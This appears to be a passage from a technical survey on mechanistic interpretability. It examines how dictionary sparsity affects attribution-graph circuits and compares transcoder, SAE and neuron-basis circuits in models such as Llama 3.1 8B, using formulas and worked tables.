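The Sparse Transformer is a good first test case because researchers could compare every graph with the model's own neurons. They could train per-layer transcoders at $K = 4$, 8, 16 and 32, with five seeds at each level and the same width and data throughout, for a total of 100 small dictionaries across five layers. They could then compare the graphs for each prompt to see whether the correct $K$ also gives the most accurate circuits, or only slightly better features.

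A second stage would repeat this on an ordinary language model such as Gemma 2 2B, with at least a hundred prompts for each of several behaviours. A pilot could save compute by using the existing Gemma Scope dictionaries, but measuring variation between seeds would require training new ones. The study should compare cross-layer transcoders separately, since they may respond differently to a strict sparsity limit.

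All the graphs should have the same number of nodes after pruning, because a difference in size would limit their overlap. A graph with 50 nodes and one with 200 can't have a Jaccard index above 0.25, even if the larger graph contains the smaller one.

For two L0 levels $a$ and $b$, the effect of sparsity on agreement would be

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar J_{aa} + \bar J_{bb}}{2} - \bar J_{ab}.$$

Here $\bar J_{aa}$ and $\bar J_{bb}$ are the average overlaps between different seeds at the same level, and $\bar J_{ab}$ is the average overlap between levels. Five seeds would give ten pairs within each level and 25 pairs between them. If the average overlaps are 0.50 and 0.40 within the two levels and 0.44 between them, $\Delta$ is only 0.01, and almost all the disagreement comes from the seeds. If the overlap between levels is 0.20 instead, $\Delta$ is 0.25, and sparsity has a large effect. The researchers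 should calculate $\Delta$ separately for features, edges, groups and the order of steps. Whoever forms or labels the groups shouldn't know which L0 a graph came from.

The last step is to test the graphs' predictions on the original model. The intervention should come from outside the dictionaries, so that none has an advantage. For the Dallas prompt, researchers could train a simple classifier to detect Texas in the model's activations, remove the direction it uses at a chosen layer, and measure how far the score for "Austin" falls. They would need to record each graph's prediction of that fall beforehand. The test should include both weak and strong interventions, because attribution graphs are much less reliable when an intervention alters which features are active. To check whether the model uses a step that is missing from a graph, researchers could also stop later layers from reading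 the Texas direction, as Lange and colleagues suggest for skipped steps.

If $\Delta$ were large for features but close to zero for groups and the order of steps, and the predictions were equally accurate at every L0, then sparsity would change only which features make up the explanation. If the Texas step disappeared at low L0 but removing the Texas direction still stopped the model from answering "Austin", then the sparser dictionary would have missed a step that the model uses.

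## Can circuits be found without relying on one sparsity level?

A circuit built from a model's own neurons doesn't depend on a dictionary's L0, because it uses no dictionary. It doesn't need error nodes either, since the neurons' contributions in an MLP block add up exactly to the block's output. Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are more useful for circuits than this implies. Choosing which neurons to keep still sets a level of sparsity, though. Other approaches keep the dictionary but use a rule to choose L0, or compare circuits at several L0s.

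### Neurons instead of outputs

Neurons did badly in some earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the wrong numbers, according to Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. An MLP block's output is

$$m = \sum_i a_i\, d_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ after the nonlinear function and $d_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron writes. Earlier work often used the coordinates of $m$ as the model's own units. But each neuron writes to nearly all of these coordinates, so even if one neuron decides an answer, its effect is spread over thousands of them. The activations $a_i$ avoid this problem. The nonlinear function also acts on each activation separately, which gives the model a reason to line up its features with single neurons.

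The group compared the options on Llama 3.1 8B, using the subject-verb sentences from Marks and colleagues' work. For each of four sentence types, they found a circuit with 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. The score $s$ was the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they held everything outside it at its average activation and calculated

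$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit at its average. This kind of faithfulness concerns only the output, not the steps that lead to it. They also ran the reverse test, with only the circuit held at its average. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the result should be close to 0.

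They first ranked neurons with integrated gradients, which moves an activation in small steps from its value in one sentence of a pair to its value in the other and averages the slope of the score along the way. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, though SAE features did somewhat better than either.

A faster method called RelP closed the remaining gap. Like an attribution graph, it freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, and it also freezes part of the MLP's nonlinear function. It then calculates a neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of the score in this simplified model. RelP also corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two numbers. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by the slope of the product with respect to that number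 also gives 6. The two shares therefore add up to 12, so RelP halves each one to bring the total back to 6.

With RelP, a circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect results on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 200 is less than 0.05% of the total. The neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits of SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could include error terms as nodes.

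This is good evidence that neurons can match one set of SAEs on a simple task, but it doesn't show how SAEs with another L0 would have done. The sentences are also very uniform, so the average activations probably already indicate that a verb comes next, and the circuit only has to determine whether it is singular or plural. On the "greater than" task in GPT-2 described earlier, a handful of transcoder features did the same work as many more neurons.

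A small set of neurons can also have many edges between them. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

A neuron circuit is useful as an explanation only if people can tell what its neurons do. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they usually can. Neurons in current models can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata treats these as two separate "poles". In early checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

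Cammarata's explanation is that neurons grow from one concept into neighbouring ones as the model trains. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixes unrelated things. But Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.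 This measure suits circuits well, since an edge depends on what a unit outputs. But it covers only concepts that appear together, so it could miss a neuron that has unrelated roles in different texts.

The same study found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A neuron circuit could therefore have many small parts that each make sense. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

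Critics think the broader conclusions go too far. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Most neurons could still have one job if Hilton is right, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them work together.

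Neurons also exist only inside MLP blocks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would create too much interference. If so, neurons could be good units for describing what the MLPs do, but researchers would still need something like a dictionary for the residual stream.

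### The threshold for keeping neurons

In a neuron circuit, the number of units depends on a cutoff the researcher sets after the model is trained. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. This is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

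The remaining 7.8% depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the test left one block untouched because that block runs on every token. Counting its neurons too raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% gave the same rise in loss.

The post also measured 23 open models, allowing each a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose. The other families that don't use mixture-of-experts showed the same pattern.

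| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma model has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. The dictionaries described earlier use far fewer features, but they approximate their models much less closely. The gap between these neuron counts and the 200 neurons in the verb circuit comes mostly from differences between the tests. The loss test sets the discarded neurons to zero and measures predictions on all kinds of text, while the verb test sets them to their averages and measures one difference between two words.

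A cutoff can also hide an effect that is spread over many neurons. In a later test, Arora and colleagues kept only neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score. If 30 neurons each contributed 0.3%, the circuit would leave out all of them, although together they would supply 9%. This is the same problem as pruning away every part of a split feature, except that here the effect is split up in the model itself. An advantage of neurons is that researchers can change the cutoff in seconds without changing the neurons, whereas a dictionary with a different L0 has different features.

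### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose the sparsity of a dictionary by asking how many bits it takes to send someone the activations. For each active feature, the sender has to say which feature it is and how strong it is. With $D$ features in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each activation, the description length per token is at most about

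$$\mathrm{DL} = L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The best dictionary is the one that gives the shortest description of the activations while keeping the error below a chosen limit. A very low L0 isn't always best, because keeping the error down then usually requires a much wider dictionary, and identifying each active feature in a wider dictionary takes more bits.

For a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006, so the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin than the paper's figure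 implies. The SAE also loses 7% of the variance, while the two alternatives lose none.

The criterion worked well on images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with different L0s and widths but the same error. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 learned features that looked like whole digits, and narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments. A dictionary in between gave the shortest description, and its features were strokes that several digits share.

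It is less clear that the criterion would find a middle level for a language model, because doubling the dictionary's width adds only one bit per active feature. According to Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, a dictionary with 131,072 features and 128 active has about the same error as one with 2.1 million features and 34 active. At 7 bits per activation, the description length falls from 3,072 bits to 952. The wider, sparser dictionary is therefore better by this criterion, although greater width and greater sparsity both tend to increase absorption. This calculation relies on a fitted curve, but it suggests that the shortest description could come from the widest dictionary that is feasible to train.

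Description length can also reward absorption directly. A more exact version of the measure uses entropy. If a feature is active with probability $p$, reporting whether it is active takes $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average. In the earlier example, 10% of tokens start with S and 1% are the word "short".

| Dictionary | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 0.11 | 0.550 |
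| "Short" absorbs the S direction | 0.10 | 0.517 |
| Separate features, with "short" reported only when "starts with S" is active | 0.11 | 0.516 |

With ordinary features, absorption gives the shorter description. The correct features give a very slightly shorter one only if the code uses the fact that "short" always starts with S. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that such a hierarchical code is always shorter than using separate features for the special case and for everything else. But the dictionary's design then has to include the hierarchy, somewhat as a Matryoshka SAE does.

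The description-length criterion is more helpful with feature splitting. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, adding a third feature for when both are active lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If they are active together on 5% of tokens, the third feature lowers the description length to 0.859 bits. A plain sparsity penalty would favour adding the third feature in both cases, while description length favours it only when the two features often appear together.

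The researcher still has to train a range of dictionaries to choose from and set the allowed error, and a looser limit generally leads to a lower L0. The precision of the activations also affects the result. The method assumes that people can understand each feature separately and add up the explanations. Most importantly, the shortest description of the activations may not match the steps that the model performs.

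### Letting each input set the number

Different tokens can need different numbers of features, even when the whole dictionary has one L0. In the French and poetry example, the right number was 0, 1 or 2, depending on the input. Adaptive methods such as SoftSAE let the number vary from token to token, which removes the most obvious fault of a fixed limit.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU still need a limit on the number of active features, because minimizing reconstruction error alone would push that number towards its maximum. In BatchTopK, the trainer sets the average number, while in JumpReLU it depends on the strength of a penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to adjust the average automatically using decoder similarity, but this needed a lot of tuning in real models.

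Top-AFA's stopping rule assumes that features have perpendicular writing directions of length 1. The squared length of an activation then equals the sum of the squared feature activations, so the method can add features until the two match. For feature activations of 4 and 3, both are 25. But if the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the squared length is 37, and the rule would keep adding features to account for the missing 12, although the two correct features already explain the whole activation. With a similarity of −0.5, the squared length is 13, and the rule would stop after the first feature, whose squared activation is already 16. The directions of related concepts often overlap, so this assumption could matter a great deal in a language model.

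Adapting the number of active features also doesn't prevent absorption. If the feature for "short" includes the S direction, that word takes one fewer active feature to represent, whether or not the limit is fixed.

### Repeating the analysis at several levels

A researcher could build circuits from dictionaries with different L0s and keep the steps that recur, instead of looking for the best L0. Parekh's consensus over pruning settings is similar, but all of its circuits use the same features, so it doesn't test the features themselves as changing L0 does.

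A step that recurs across dictionaries is more likely to be true if the dictionaries make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of four dictionaries has an 80% chance of finding any given true step and a 30% chance of including any given false one. The table compares independent mistakes with a case in which one false step in ten comes from a bias shared by all four.

| Keep a step if it appears in | True steps kept | False steps kept, independent mistakes | False steps kept, some shared bias |
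|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen dictionary | 80% | 30% | 37% |
| At least three of four | 82% | 8% | 18% |
| All four | 41% | 1% | 11% |

Requiring a step to appear in at least three of the four dictionaries is a good rule here, because it removes most false steps without losing true ones. Requiring all four discards more than half of the true steps. If the dictionaries share a bias, it also leaves many false ones, and adding more dictionaries of the same kind would never bring the remaining share below 10%.

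Dictionaries with different L0s probably share biases. They all learn from the same activations, represent each feature as one direction, and favour explanations with few active features. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, so an absorbed feature could easily recur across L0s. Cross-layer transcoders may skip the same step at every L0, since a shortcut that reconstructs perfectly adds no error at any of them. If a passage is common in the training data, several transcoders could memorise it even though the model doesn't.

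A step may be real even if it doesn't recur across dictionaries. If a Texas feature appears at high L0 and disappears at low L0, the sparser dictionary may have absorbed it into its "Dallas" feature. Counting the dictionaries in which a step appears would give both equal weight, although there is good reason to trust the less sparse one more here. A useful control would be to repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. Any structure that recurs there can't have been learned.

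Agreement is more convincing when the methods have different weaknesses. Arora and colleagues used neurons to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct outputs the capital of the state containing Dallas, a task Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of 257 important neurons, choosing those with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". The groups matched those in the earlier study. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model output the capitals of other states instead, which a fault caused by training a dictionary can't explain.

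The researchers knew which groups they were looking for when they picked the 23 neurons, so the matching labels are weaker evidence than the intervention. Changing one group, the neurons for the general concept of a state, didn't alter the model's top answer. But one "say a capital" neuron had a consistent effect across 50 similar questions, and changing its activation made the model answer most of them with the state instead of its capital. The neuron and transcoder methods both freeze the attention patterns when they trace connections, so their agreement doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas".
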